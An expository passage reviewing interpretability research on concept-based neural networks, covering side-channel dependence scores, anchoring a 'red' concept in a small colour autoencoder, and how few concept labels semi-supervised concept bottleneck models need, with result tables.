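### Testing what the answer depends on

Free units can also duplicate the labelled ones. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* that removing correlations does not prevent this, because correlation only measures straight-line relationships. For example, a free unit could be high whenever the "bed" unit is very high or very low. The two could then have zero correlation, although one gives information about the other. Zabounidis and colleagues consider it unclear how well concept whitening separates concepts.

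They propose checking this by swapping values between images. If the labelled concepts are sufficient for the task and the network relies on them, replacing an image's concept values with those from a random image should ruin accuracy, while replacing its free values in the same way should make little difference.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turn a similar idea into a score. They run the network normally to get an answer $y_x$. They then run it with the free units cut off from the image, by averaging its predictions over the free values from the training images, to get $\bar y_x$. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the two answers agree:

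$$\mathrm{SIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf 1[y_x=\bar y_x]$$

A score of 60% on 1,000 test images means the free units changed the answer for 400 of them. (The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but its formula gives about 56% to 64%.) Debot and Marra found that leading models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their free units. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two answers reduced this dependence and made human corrections to the concepts more useful.

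A score can be low even when the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can express the rule, so a network whose final layer is a weighted sum has to use its free units. A more complex final layer could rely on the concepts alone, but it would be harder to understand.

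### Anchoring the colour red

Two experiments with colours test how much labelling a single concept can organise a network's arrangement of the others. Both use a very small network that takes in a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, compresses it into a short list of numbers, and rebuilds the colour from that list. In *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, the list had four numbers. Training pulled colours labelled "red" towards a fixed point and pushed different colours apart. The other primary and secondary colours settled at regular positions around a circle, like a colour wheel, although none had a fixed point of its own.

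Two things besides the red anchor helped form the wheel. A second label, "vibrant", pulled bright, saturated colours into a flat plane, and colours already have a simple geometry, since similar ones have similar amounts of red, green and blue. The write-up acknowledges both. The anchor clearly fixed where red would be, so nobody had to search for it after training.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, went further and tried to delete red. They scaled each list $\hat z$ to length 1 and added a penalty of $1-\hat z\cdot v$ for samples labelled red, where $v$ is 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere. On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had the label.

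The supervision was less sparse than that percentage suggests. The samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour came up nearly 190 times. Labelling a single colour would cover 0.2% of the samples.

The researchers then set the first unit's weights to zero. The table shows how much this raised the error in the reconstructed colour. For comparison, guessing the red value at random would give an error of about 0.33.

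| Colour | Red anchored | Red anchored, other colours pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first network, deleting the "red" unit also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red. The network had evidently used the same unit for both. The label ensured that the unit represented red but did not stop it from representing anything else. To reserve the unit for red, the researchers had to push every sample away from it early in training and give the network a fifth unit.

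These figures come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs. On average, the deletion was less selective. Fraser and Wielopolski had to adjust each penalty's strength by hand during training. They present the work as a controlled test and leave open whether the method would work with less orderly concepts.

### How many labelled images are enough

Another way to use fewer labels is to give every concept a unit but label only some of the images. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* estimates the missing labels from the most similar labelled images. It also makes a second estimate by comparing each concept with different parts of the image, and trains the two estimates to agree. With one labelled photograph per bird species, concept accuracy was 89.0% and species accuracy was 66.7%. With 20% of photographs labelled, these rose to 92.1% and 70.1%.

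Birds are an easy case for this approach because photographs of the same species share concept labels, and the network is given the species of every training photograph. Concept labels for one photograph per species are therefore enough to label all the rest.

Results on white blood cells show why we can't use accuracy on the final task to judge how many labels are enough. With 10% of images labelled, the full method got 94.0% of concepts and 99.7% of cell types right. Without the image comparison, it got only 60.5% of concepts right, but still got 99.6% of cell types right.

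Yang, Xiao and colleagues tested a wider range of label shares in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026). Their model, HyperCBM, also learns which concepts tend to go together. One dataset had 671 ultrasound scans of a dangerous placenta condition and 45 concepts, and another had 3,205 photographs of skin conditions and 22 concepts. The table gives averages over five runs.

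| Images with concept labels | Placenta: concept accuracy (%) | Placenta: concept AUC | Placenta: diagnosis AUC | Skin: concept accuracy (%) | Skin: concept AUC | Skin: diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 86.1 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 81.6 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 88.3 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 84.2 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 89.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 84.9 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 90.4 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

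With 1% of the labels, the concept AUC on the skin photographs was 0.51, hardly better than chance, although the concept accuracy of 86.1% suggests that a few labels are enough. Even with every label, the concept AUC reached only 0.62.

Diagnosis needed far fewer concept labels. With 10% of them, HyperCBM's diagnosis AUC on the placenta scans was 0.88, close to the 0.91 of an ordinary ResNet, while its concept AUC was 0.64. Like the concept embedding model, HyperCBM represents each concept with several numbers, which can easily carry information about the diagnosis beyond the concept itself (leakage).

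Yang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the concepts matter. Two radiologists agreed that the concept heatmaps highlighted the right regions, though the paper doesn't report how many maps they checked. The researchers also set every concept with a score above 0.1 to zero, using a low threshold for counting a concept as present. This lowered the diagnosis AUC on the placenta scans from 0.87 to 0.70, so the model clearly used those concepts. But 0.70 is still well above chance, so some of the evidence for the diagnosis reached the output without them.
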